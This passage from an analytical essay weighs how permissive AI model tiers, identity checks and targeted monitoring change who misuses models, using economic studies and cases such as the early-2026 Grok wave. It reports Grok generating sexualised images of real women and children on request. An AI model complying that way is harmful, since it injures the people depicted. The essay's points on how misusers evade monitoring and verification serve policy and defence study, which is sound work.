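These offenders used a mixture of mainstream, open-weight and uncensored models. WormGPT may not have worked well for its users, since CrowdStrike recognised its involvement from flaws that both kinds of ransomware shared. A handful of cases are too few to show how common each choice is, and investigators can link an attack to a model only when there are identifiable traces. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that AI agents had largely carried out but, according to Transmit Security, could not identify the model.

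AI companies can identify misuse of their own models more reliably. Anthropic, for example, has reported that a cyber-espionage group used its coding assistant to run common hacking tools on a larger scale, as Hughes and colleagues recount. Such reports show that some serious offenders use strict models, but not what proportion do, because each company sees only its own users.

Security companies have a different bias, because alarming findings help them sell protection. CrowdStrike's headline figure for 2025 is an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". This counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made a difference to the attack. The bias matters less when comparing models, because a security company can sell protection against misuse of ChatGPT as easily as against WormGPT.

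Most offenders could still use mainstream models even if sorting were strong. In the earlier example, 60% of misusers were on the strict option despite its much lower misuse rate. Forum posts and criminal cases are some evidence of which models most misusers use, but comparing misuse rates also requires knowing how many harmless people use each model, and none of these studies measured that.

Researchers know even less about which models extremists choose. Much of the public evidence comes from attacks and prosecutions, and it often emerges long after the person used AI. A commercial chatbot's provider may have records of that use, while a model run at home may have left only files on the person's computer. Known cases therefore probably overstate the share of extremists who use mainstream models.

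Extremists may also choose models differently from professional criminals. A fraudster who uses AI every day will notice if a model is slow or unreliable. Someone planning a single attack may want only a few answers and has a strong reason to avoid a company that could alert the police, so they may prefer a private, uncensored model even if it is less capable. But a person who becomes radicalised while talking to an everyday chatbot may never think of switching, particularly if it keeps answering.

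## Does a permissive option add misuse or only move it?

Whether a permissive model adds harm depends on what its misusers would have done without it. Some already intend harm and pick the model that suits them, which is selection. For example, a fraudster might leave a strict model after it refuses to write his phishing emails. Others would never have tried, so their misuse is new, a form of moral hazard. A student who wouldn't go looking for an uncensored model might make a fake nude of a classmate if an app on his phone offers the feature. A third group would have misused another model. A hacker might drop the weaker model she runs at home because the new permissive tier is more capable. Displacement usually means misuse that moves elsewhere when a model blocks it, but misuse can also move to a new option.

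All three people raise the permissive model's misuse rate by the same amount. The student's misuse is entirely new, while the fraudster and the hacker add harm only to the extent that the permissive model helps them more than their old one did.

### How economists separate selection from changed behaviour

Lenders have a similar problem. If people with expensive loans default more often, it may be because high interest rates attract riskier borrowers or because they make any borrower less likely to repay. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these explanations with an experiment at a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year.

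The lender posted loan offers to about 58,000 former customers, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. About 5,000 people applied. Once a loan officer had approved an application, a computer revealed the rate the customer would pay. For a randomly chosen 41% of these customers, it was lower than the rate in the letter.

Suppose a lender sent letters offering some people loans at 11% a month and others at 7%, then surprised some of those who accepted 11% by lowering their rate to 7%. Everyone now paying 7% has the same contract, so if those who had agreed to 11% default more, the higher offer must have attracted riskier borrowers. Everyone who agreed to 11% made the same choice, so any difference in default between those who still pay 11% and those who now pay 7% must come from the rate itself.

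Karlan and Zinman found more evidence of changed behaviour than of selection. The lender had also promised some randomly chosen borrowers a low rate on future loans if they repaid on time, which cut defaults by 13–21%. People who accepted higher offers defaulted slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. However, everyone in the experiment was a former customer with a good repayment record. First-time borrowers normally defaulted twice as often as repeat ones, so selection may be stronger among new customers, who would also be the main concern for a new AI tier.

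The experiment could not show why riskier borrowers might accept a high rate. Some may have had unreliable incomes, while others may have expected to make little effort to repay. *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2013) examined the second kind of choice, in which people choose a contract based on how they expect to behave under it, among employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. New union contracts changed the health plans offered to different groups of workers at different times, which helped the researchers estimate how cover affected people's spending.

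In a simple version of their model, an employee's medical spending is:

spending = λ + ω(1 − c)

Here c is the share of the bill that the employee pays, λ is what the employee would spend without insurance, and ω is the extra they would spend if insurance paid for everything. Two employees might both spend $2,000 without insurance, but with full cover one spends $2,100 and the other $3,500. The second is more likely to choose full cover because they benefit more from it, even though they are no sicker than the first.

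Einav and colleagues estimated that ω mattered about as much as health when employees chose between a no-deductible and a high-deductible plan. Those who picked the high deductible tended to be the people whose spending would fall least. An employer that offers such a plan as an option will therefore save less than it would expect from an experiment that assigned plans at random.

For AI, λ would be the harm someone attempts with a strict model, and ω the extra harm they would attempt with a permissive one. If people with a high ω seek out permissive models, a trial that gave one to random members of the public would underestimate how much misuse such models add among the people who choose them, because most participants would have no use for one.

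### An experiment on a refusal menu

An AI provider could adapt Karlan and Zinman's design by asking new users which strictness level they want, recording the answer, and then randomly giving some of them the other level. The table shows invented numbers of misusers per 10,000 users. The figures for people who got what they chose, 158 and 2, match the starting case of the running example.

| | Got the permissive model | Got the strict model |
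|---|---|---|
| Chose the permissive model | 158 | 120 |
| Chose the strict model | 3 | 2 |

Without the experiment, the provider would see only the 158 and the 2, a gap of 156. The two groups using the strict model differ only in which model they chose, so selection accounts for 118 of that gap (120 minus 2). Access to the permissive model accounts for the other 38 (158 minus 120). Among people who chose the strict model, access adds only one misuser per 10,000, so in this example the permissive model increases misuse most among the people who want it.

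Giving a permissive model to people who didn't ask for it would put others at risk who had not agreed to take part. Karlan and Zinman avoided a similar problem because their surprise could only lower a customer's interest rate. The provider could give the strict model to everyone who chooses it, and keep a random half of those who choose the permissive model on the strict one for the first eight weeks. This would not measure the 3 in the table, the figure for people who choose the strict model but get the permissive one. The other three figures are enough to separate selection from the effect of access on the people who want it.

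Even this version has drawbacks. A security team in the middle of an attack can't wait eight weeks, so the provider would need to exempt urgent cases before drawing lots. Applicants should know that the wait is random and that researchers will examine their requests, but telling them will deter some misusers. The results would then apply to a tier whose users know they are being watched. Providers also shouldn't loosen their safeguards on biological weapons to measure misuse, so they would have to run the experiment on less dangerous subjects, where the balance between selection and new misuse may be different.

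Reviewers would have to measure misuse by what people asked for, since the strict model will give fewer harmful answers whoever is using it. They should not know which model received a request. They also couldn't rely on an automated classifier alone. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used an AI classifier to search public conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok for sexualised images of real people. The classifier flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. If false alarms are more common on one model than on the other, they will look like a difference in misuse.

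Like the positive correlation test, the experiment would need many users. If all 50,750 people who choose the permissive model in the running example took part, the provider could expect about 400 misusers in the half with immediate access and 305 in the half that waits. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

No sample size would reveal displacement, though, because the provider sees the same fall in the rate whether people give up or take their requests to an uncensored model. When the rate falls from 158 to 120 among people who have to wait, either could explain the difference of 38.

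### What a provider sees when it closes a permissive tier

Closing a tier creates the same blind spot on a larger scale. In the running example, the permissive tier has 800 misusers and the strict model has 200. Suppose the provider closes the permissive tier, and 500 of its misusers go to an uncensored model, 200 return to the strict model and 100 give up. The provider's misusers fall by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, but the total number of misusers falls by only 10%, to 900.

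Counting misusers doesn't show how much help they get. As before, suppose the strict model gives one misuser in ten the help they want, and the permissive and uncensored models each give it to one in two. Before the closure, 420 misusers succeed, 400 on the permissive tier and 20 on the strict model. After it, 290 succeed, 250 with the uncensored model and 40 with the strict one. Total successful misuse falls by 31%, but the provider sees it fall by 90%, from 420 to 40.

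Both figures depend on where the 800 go.

| Go to an uncensored model | Return to the strict model | Give up | Fall in successful misuse the provider sees | Fall in total successful misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 100 | 90% | 31% |
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 90% | 79% |
| 750 | 40 | 10 | 94% | 5% |
| 100 | 600 | 100 | 81% | 69% |

The provider cannot tell the first two cases apart, although closing the tier prevents far more harm in the second. Its own figures look best when nearly everyone moves to an uncensored model, which is when closing the tier prevents the least harm, and worst when most misusers return to the strict model, even though that model refuses most of them.

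The general formula for the fall in total successful misuse is:

fall = 800 × (p − d × u − r × s)

Here p, u and s are the success rates on the permissive, uncensored and strict models, d is the share of the 800 who move to the uncensored model, and r is the share who return to the strict one. The effect of closing the tier depends heavily on u. If u is only 0.2 because the uncensored model is too weak for many misusers' plans, closing the tier in the original case cuts total successful misuse by 67% instead of 31%. If u is above 0.76, perhaps because the uncensored model never refuses and nobody can ban its users, closing the tier increases successful misuse.

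The 100 who give up are also an imperfect measure of how much new misuse the tier created. Someone who would never have tried fraud without the tier may have learned from it how useful AI can be, and may move to an uncensored model after it closes. Closing the tier would then not stop that person's fraud, even though the tier led to it. It would also take the permissive model away from 49,950 harmless users.

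### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest case of AI misuse growing quickly is the wave of sexualised images that Grok produced in early 2026. xAI had added image editing to Grok in December 2025. Anyone on the social network X could reply to a photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests to undress women and children in real photos began to spread late that month. On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

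Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Three groups estimated how many were sexualised:

| Estimate | Images examined | Share that met the definition | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | At least 41% (sexualised images of women) | 1.8 million |
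| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65% (sexualised images of men, women or children) | Just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% (people in minimal clothing) | Not given |

The New York Times' figure is the most cautious. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition, and its total includes an estimated 23,000 images of children, based on 101 in its sample. It did not examine users' prompts, so its count may include invented people as well as altered photos of real ones, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a share without separating real people from invented ones. Even so, all three estimates suggest that sexualised images made up a large part of Grok's output.

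Much of this misuse was probably new. Grok was already part of X, so most people didn't have to choose a permissive model to take part. Before Grok, according to Fontana and colleagues, someone who wanted such an image had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. With Grok, they could do all of this with a single public reply. This cut the extra effort in the inequality for a user's choice almost to zero, so people who had never wanted these images enough to seek out a special tool could now make them.

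Existing websites were also too small to have supplied this many images. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since a video takes more work than an edited photo and nobody counts what people make in private with "nudify" apps. The number of images also doesn't show how many people made them. Some may have thought they were joining in a joke, so they might not count as misusers if misuse requires intent to do serious harm, even though the people in the photos were harmed.

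The case is less informative about the effect of refusal strictness alone. Grok rarely refused these requests, but it was also new, free, easy to use and promoted by its owner, and each request showed other people that they could make one too. A permissive model that users had to find and install would probably have produced much less new misuse.

### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Many people evidently didn't value the feature enough to pay for it, although some of those who left will have been harmless users. About a week later X said it would also stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced some images of women in leotards and swimsuits.

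After the restrictions, Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. About 50,000 contained an image they could examine. In 3.05% of these, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. Comparing that with the 41% or 65% from January would exaggerate the improvement, because the earlier estimates counted sexualised images regardless of what the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions, so they could not tell whether the rate had fallen.

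By then a small group was responsible for much of the misuse. Of the 839 users with confirmed cases, 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. We would expect this if the restrictions had put off casual users and left the determined ones, though the January data don't show whether requests were already this concentrated.

Some users may have moved, but nobody appears to have tracked where they went. The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Other tools also remain easy to find. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites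 another Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps people could use to make such images.

### Where people go when a website closes

Studies that tracked people after other closures have found mixed results. MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which banned publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other sites that hosted such material. They estimated the expected activity in each site's sections for fakes from trends in its other pornographic sections.

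On one site, the section for fakes received 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new or returning contributors. On another site, the section for AI-generated images received 103 more posts a week. A 4chan board where people ask for such images received 3,294 more posts a week, but the statistical support for this increase was weaker, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the new law and the closure mainly moved activity instead of suppressing it.

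But displacement may not explain the whole increase. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over several years, or fewer than 200 a week, so its former users would have had to post far more than before to account for the increase. Better image generators could have increased the number of fakes without affecting the other sections. On the first site, the rise also began before the House vote. The study cannot separate the law's effect from the closure's, but it found no sign that the two together reduced activity on these sites.

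Reddit's restrictions on two extreme communities had a more encouraging result. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner. Both set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels from the average before the move.

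The average user posted more on the new sites than on Reddit. In The_Donald's case, this was because its most active members were the ones who moved. The researchers matched people who had kept the same username and found that they had written an average of 127 posts each in their last four months on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members. After moving, they typically posted about 40% less. Counting only the people on the new site would have wrongly suggested that moving made them post more. But posts about The_Donald's favourite targets became more toxic after the move, so fewer posts did not mean proportionately less harm.

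The same research group reached a different conclusion about Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and the site stayed offline until 25 February. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used data from volunteers who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing to compare people who had used Parler with similar people who had used only other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble.

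| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | 7.4 points lower | 17.6 points lower |
| Other fringe sites | 10.9 points higher | 15.9 points higher |

Parler's closure had no significant effect on its users' total fringe activity, because an increase on other sites roughly cancelled out the fall on Parler.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Reddit study covered only posts on each community's old and new sites, so anyone who went elsewhere, or who read without posting, seemed to have stopped. The Parler study covered 11 fringe platforms and counted visits as well as posts. The users' situations also differed. Parler's users could join similar existing sites at a time of intense political interest, while Reddit's users had to follow their community to a new site and could stay on Reddit for everything else.

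An AI provider that closes a permissive tier can't see what its former users do elsewhere, just as the Reddit researchers couldn't have without data from the new websites. Displacement may also be more complete than it was for Reddit, because a forum loses much of its value when its members scatter, while an uncensored model works just as well for one person as for a thousand. The effort of finding such a model and its weaker capabilities would probably stop many of the people who used Grok because using it took only a reply, but not a professional fraudster who can pay for a hosted uncensored model and needs only convincing emails.

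## How much do identity checks change who gets permissive access?

A provider can try to keep misusers off a permissive tier by checking people who apply for access. This sorts users twice, first when they decide whether to apply and again when the provider decides whom to approve. The check can work even if it never catches anyone, as long as it deters misusers from applying.

Under Spence's condition, a signal is useful only if it is harder for one kind of person to send than for another. Suppose the security researcher and the fraudster from the earlier example each value the permissive model's answers at $200 a month. An identity check takes the researcher an hour. The fraudster must either risk giving his real name or buy a stolen identity for, say, $150. If the stolen identity gets him six months of access, he receives $1,200 worth of answers, so he will buy it. If the provider bans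 him after a week, he receives less than $50 worth and won't try again. Whether the check satisfies Spence's condition can therefore depend on how quickly the provider notices misuse.

A check can also reveal facts that predict intent. A passport is almost useless for this, because most misusers have one. A record of reporting vulnerabilities to software makers is more informative, since criminals have less reason to build one. However, it is better evidence of skill than of good intentions. Employers in Spence's model need a signal of ability because they want the ablest applicants. But an AI provider that selects for ability may let in fewer misusers, and those who get through will be more capable.

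### What applicants have to show

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's defensive cybersecurity tier, must be adults with a paid plan and must pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in, and a passkey stored on a phone does not qualify. Organisations go through a separate review for Blue or Red, and signing a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned work, and it considers whether they would strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

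Anthropic's requirements for its cybersecurity programme rise with the level of access.

| Level | What applicants must show | Security measures organisations must attest to | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Photo ID, and business registration for organisations; a description of their security work | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced at least weekly | Two days |
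| Red Team Access | The same, plus a record in security testing | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authority to test systems such as power grids; work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Also single sign-on and malware protection | None |

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one strong proof, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar document. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots as evidence, which fits Spence's condition because a misuser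 can fake them easily.

Both companies also restrict what approved customers can do for others. OpenAI bans them from reselling Daybreak access, relaying outsiders' requests or building Daybreak into products for outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and doesn't let the clients prompt the model themselves. Without such rules, one approved account could serve hundreds of people the provider never checked, as an account behind a WormGPT service could.

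The biology programmes put more weight on institutions. OpenAI asks for a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. On another form for biology research, it asks organisations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by their staff. In August 2026 Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up its programme for life scientists and had just enrolled the first participants.

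### How strict a gate has to be

In the starting case of the running example, 800 misusers and 49,950 other people want the permissive model. Suppose 10% of the misusers and 70% of the others pass the identity check. The permissive model then has 80 misusers among its 35,045 users, or 0.23%, compared with 1.58% without the check. Its users are still more than twice as likely as the average user to be misusers.

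The general formula is:

misusers per legitimate user on the tier = (800 ÷ 49,950) × (share of misusers who get through ÷ share of others who get through)

Misusers were 16 times as likely as other people to choose the permissive model. To bring the tier's misuse rate down to the population average, the gate has to offset that difference by making misusers one-sixteenth as likely as others to get through. If 70% of legitimate users pass, only about 4.4% of misusers (35 people) can, so the gate has to stop about 96% of them.

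| Gate | Misusers who get through | Others who get through | Misuse rate on the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 (100%) | 49,950 (100%) | 1.58% |
| Light check | 560 (70%) | 44,955 (90%) | 1.23% |
| Example above | 80 (10%) | 34,965 (70%) | 0.23% |
| Matches the population | 35 (4.4%) | 34,965 (70%) | 0.10% |
| Harder for everyone | 40 (5%) | 14,985 (30%) | 0.27% |

The last gate halves the number of misusers compared with the example, but it also excludes about 20,000 more legitimate users. Because it excludes a larger share of legitimate users than of misusers, the misuse rate rises slightly. A provider that looked only at the rate would think this gate was worse, even though it prevents more misuse.

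The gate in the example keeps out 14,985 legitimate users, some because they fail the check and others because they never apply. Suppose the check deters half of the misusers and a fifth of the legitimate users from applying. The provider then receives 40,360 applications and approves 87% of them. Of the 5,315 people it rejects, 94% are legitimate. The provider therefore can't infer from a high approval rate that the gate is lax, or from a large number of rejections that many misusers applied.

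Who gets permissive access depends heavily on how many legitimate users want it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. This gives many legitimate users a reason to apply, which lowers the misuse rate among applicants before Anthropic checks anyone.

### When a badge attracts the wrong applicants

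A weak check can mislead. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) examined the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify that sites deserved the seal, and dubious sites had a strong reason to want it. Its rival BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than those without it.

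The light check in the table would have a similar result. Its verified customers would be about 12 times as likely as the average user to be misusers, so a provider would be wrong to treat approval as proof of good intentions.

### What the companies have published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it approves or rejects, or how many approved customers it later removes for abuse. The public numbers are mostly counts of participants. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos, began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June. These counts don't measure how many misusers the selection kept out.

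The nearest thing to a result is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. We would expect this if the gate worked, but Mythos also had few users, Fable had been public only since June, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases, not a representative sample. The other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's verification programme was loosening safeguards on Opus and Sonnet during that period, so the lack of Mythos cases doesn't show that verified users behaved well.

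### Can access controls solve the problem?

Wybitul is optimistic about access checks and proposes that experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories and the provider set a check for each one. In pathogen biology, anyone could ask basic questions, an identity check would unlock gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certificate would unlock details of viral surface proteins. If a classifier placed an answer in a restricted category, the system would check whether the user had the right credentials.

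Wybitul argues that identity checks are a clear improvement if the provider applies them only to requests it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can get verified or accept the refusal as before, and safety need not suffer if the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

In the running example, suppose as before that one misuser in ten succeeds with the strict model and one in two with the permissive model, and that everyone the gate keeps out uses the strict model. If only the strict model existed, 100 misusers would succeed. An open permissive tier would raise that to 420, and the gated one to 132. The gate prevents nine tenths of the misuse that the open tier would add. But the gated tier still adds 32 successful misusers, in return for giving 34,965 legitimate users the answers they need. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the 32 are sending phishing emails, but not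 if they are building biological weapons.

For severe harms, identity checks need to be combined with other safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which combines giving access to vetted users with training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and protecting models from theft.

Wybitul would also put some questions that models now answer behind a check, since misusers can get help from requests that look innocent. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The estimate is based on the topics of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, so it leaves out people who use Claude through business plans or their own software. It suggests that the average user would rarely face a check, but a virologist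 would face one constantly. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at less than $2 per person. Professional certificates are harder to get, and Wybitul acknowledges that some researchers live in countries that don't offer them.

The certificates may also fail to identify the people a provider should worry about. All five biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). In one, someone wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, according to Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). A scientist with excellent credentials could make that request and intend only to publish the results. The research would still be dangerous, so the provider has to judge the project as well as the person.

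The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that used American proxies to get around regional blocks. An identity check would probably have hindered some of these users, but a government can give its scientists genuine passports and university posts.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A thief who takes over an approved account avoids the identity check, because the provider checked the original owner. In the running example, if thieves controlled one in 1,000 of the 35,045 approved accounts, they would add 35 misusers. That is as many as the whole tier could have without exceeding the population's misuse rate.

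OpenAI's security-key rule and Anthropic's weekly replacement of access keys address this problem. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access, as it already does for the higher levels. These measures make it more likely that the person using the model is the one the provider approved, but they don't help the provider judge an applicant's intent.

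Insiders are harder to stop because the provider mainly checks the organisation that applies, and Red Team Access can cover 75 of its people. If one in 1,000 of those people were a misuser, as in the example population, about 7% of teams of 75 would include at least one. Background checks should reduce that figure, though they work best on people who have already been caught doing something wrong.

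Approving whole organisations also has an advantage. Unlike individual applicants, many employees get access because their job requires it and never went looking for a model that refuses less. Their misuse rate may therefore be close to average even if the check catches nobody.

### Who gets left out

Insurers sometimes refuse entire groups, such as people who have had a stroke and want long-term care insurance, even though they could charge higher premiums for higher risk. Hendren's *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013) argues that people in these groups know so much about their own risk, and differ so much from each other, that any premium attracts mainly those who expect to cost more than they pay. Raising the premium drives out the healthier applicants, so those who remain still expect to cost more than they pay. Hendren compared people's predictions with what later happened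 to them, using data on long-term care, disability and life insurance. Those whom insurers would reject had enough private information to explain the rejections.

Independent researchers who want offensive security tools are in a similar position. Most may be honest, but they have little way to prove it, while a company can show audits, clients and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their offensive tiers for organisations, with a few exceptions at OpenAI. They may have other reasons, such as wanting an employer to take responsibility, but the effect is to exclude honest researchers along with dishonest ones because the provider can't tell them apart.

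Individuals can have trouble getting or keeping access even to the defensive tiers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain a failed identity check. In 2026, some individuals lost their Blue access because of a technical error in OpenAI's verification process, and the company asked them to apply again. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of them reports that they had access for more than a month and were then ineligible under the new check. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user describes losing access in August. We can't tell from these complaints how common the problem is. But unless the requirements had changed, at least one of the first user's two checks was wrong.

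Large organisations have more ways to argue for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. Security firms compete partly on the tools they can use, so restricting access can give approved firms a commercial advantage over equally honest rivals.

A provider can help some of the people it turns away by giving them a model's results without access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company began running Mythos 5 in August inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Customers never prompt Mythos themselves, which Anthropic considers much less risky than direct access. An attacker could still use a list of weaknesses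 in someone else's software, so the safety of this arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own. The feature launched only for Enterprise customers, and a researcher who needs to test whether an exploit works would still need access to the model.

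## Should permissive users be monitored more closely?

Some misusers will pass an identity check, and others will steal the accounts of honest people who passed one. A provider can still find them by monitoring how people use its models. Its staff can't investigate everyone, so they may want to focus on users of the permissive model, who are more likely to be misusers. But most of those users are harmless, and misusers who expect the extra attention can go elsewhere.

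### How a user's choice improves a detector

Suppose a detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of other users. If it were used on all 1,000,000 users in the running example, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 misusers but also flag 9,990 harmless users. Only 8.3% of its flags would be correct, because harmless users outnumber misusers 999 to 1.

The provider can do better by considering which model each user chose. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest here in terms of odds, the number of misusers for each harmless user:

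odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (share of misusers flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

For this detector the fraction is 90. In the whole population, the odds that a user is a misuser start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of 8.3%. The choice of model is also evidence. In the starting case, 80% of misusers and 5% of other users choose the permissive model, so that choice multiplies the odds by 16. With a flag as well, the odds are 1,440 to 999, a probability of 59%. Choosing the strict model cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

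| Users monitored | Misusers caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Permissive model only | 720 | 500 | 59% |
| Strict model only | 180 | 9,491 | 1.9% |

A provider that monitors only the 5% of users on permissive models misses 180 misusers it could have caught by monitoring everyone, but it avoids 95% of the false alarms. Its staff investigate about 1,220 flags instead of 10,890.

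Police searches can be just as uneven in what they find. *Precinct or Prejudice*, a study of New York City's stop-and-frisk policy, found that officers could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to produce one. In more than 40% of stops, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well on both models. It probably won't, because the permissive model has many legitimate dual-use users, whose work can easily look like misuse. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless permissive users instead of 1%, only 22% of its flags on that model would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 16%, the share of correct flags would fall back to 8.3%. A provider should measure false alarms separately on each model before relying on the 59% figure.

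### How misusers respond

Extra monitoring makes the permissive model riskier for misusers, so fewer of them will choose it. In the earlier case where most misusers feared being watched, only 60 of the 1,000 were on the permissive model. The same detector would catch 54 of them and again raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct, little better than with no sorting.

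Monitoring can reduce misuse even when it catches fewer people, because misusers who retreat to the strict model get less help. Suppose the provider monitors a random share of permissive users. All 800 misusers stay with the permissive model if there is no monitoring, only 80 stay if monitoring is complete, and the number falls steadily as the monitored share rises. As before, one misuser in ten succeeds with the strict model, and one in two with the permissive model or an uncensored one. The provider stops everyone it catches before they succeed, and nobody monitors the strict model.

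| Permissive users monitored | Misusers who stay | Misusers caught | Successful misusers if the rest go to the strict model | Successful misusers if the rest go to an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | 420 | 420 |
| 25% | 620 | 140 | 278 | 350 |
| 50% | 440 | 198 | 177 | 321 |
| 75% | 260 | 176 | 116 | 332 |
| All | 80 | 72 | 96 | 384 |

If misusers who leave go to the strict model, the provider prevents the most misuse by watching everyone, even though it then catches only 72 people. If they go to an uncensored model, the provider prevents more misuse by watching about half, because watching everyone would push most of them to a model that helps them just as much and that the provider can't see.

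### Why a provider might promise restraint

Watching only half the users works if misusers believe the provider will keep to that limit. The provider therefore gains from promising to do so, but it will later be tempted to break the promise. Once 440 misusers had stayed because they believed it, the provider could catch 396 of them by secretly watching everyone. If misusers expected this, most would leave first, and the provider would catch only 72.

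Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that when people can manipulate data, decisions are most accurate if the decision-maker commits to giving the data less weight than it would justify. A search engine, for example, ranks websites partly by their text, so some owners rewrite the text to rank higher. The more the ranking depends on the text, the more they rewrite it, and the less anyone can learn from it. In one illustration, a decision-maker who ignores manipulation gives the data a weight of 1, while one who keeps adjusting to people's behaviour settles at 0.7. Committing to a lower weight, such as 0.6, produces the most accurate decisions, even though the data would then justify 0.75.

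Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker cares only about accuracy, whereas an AI provider also cares about how much help misusers get. Restraint in monitoring therefore makes more sense for help that uncensored models already give, such as writing phishing messages, than for abilities that only the newest closed models have, which misusers cannot get elsewhere if they leave.

### Catching misusers and preventing misuse

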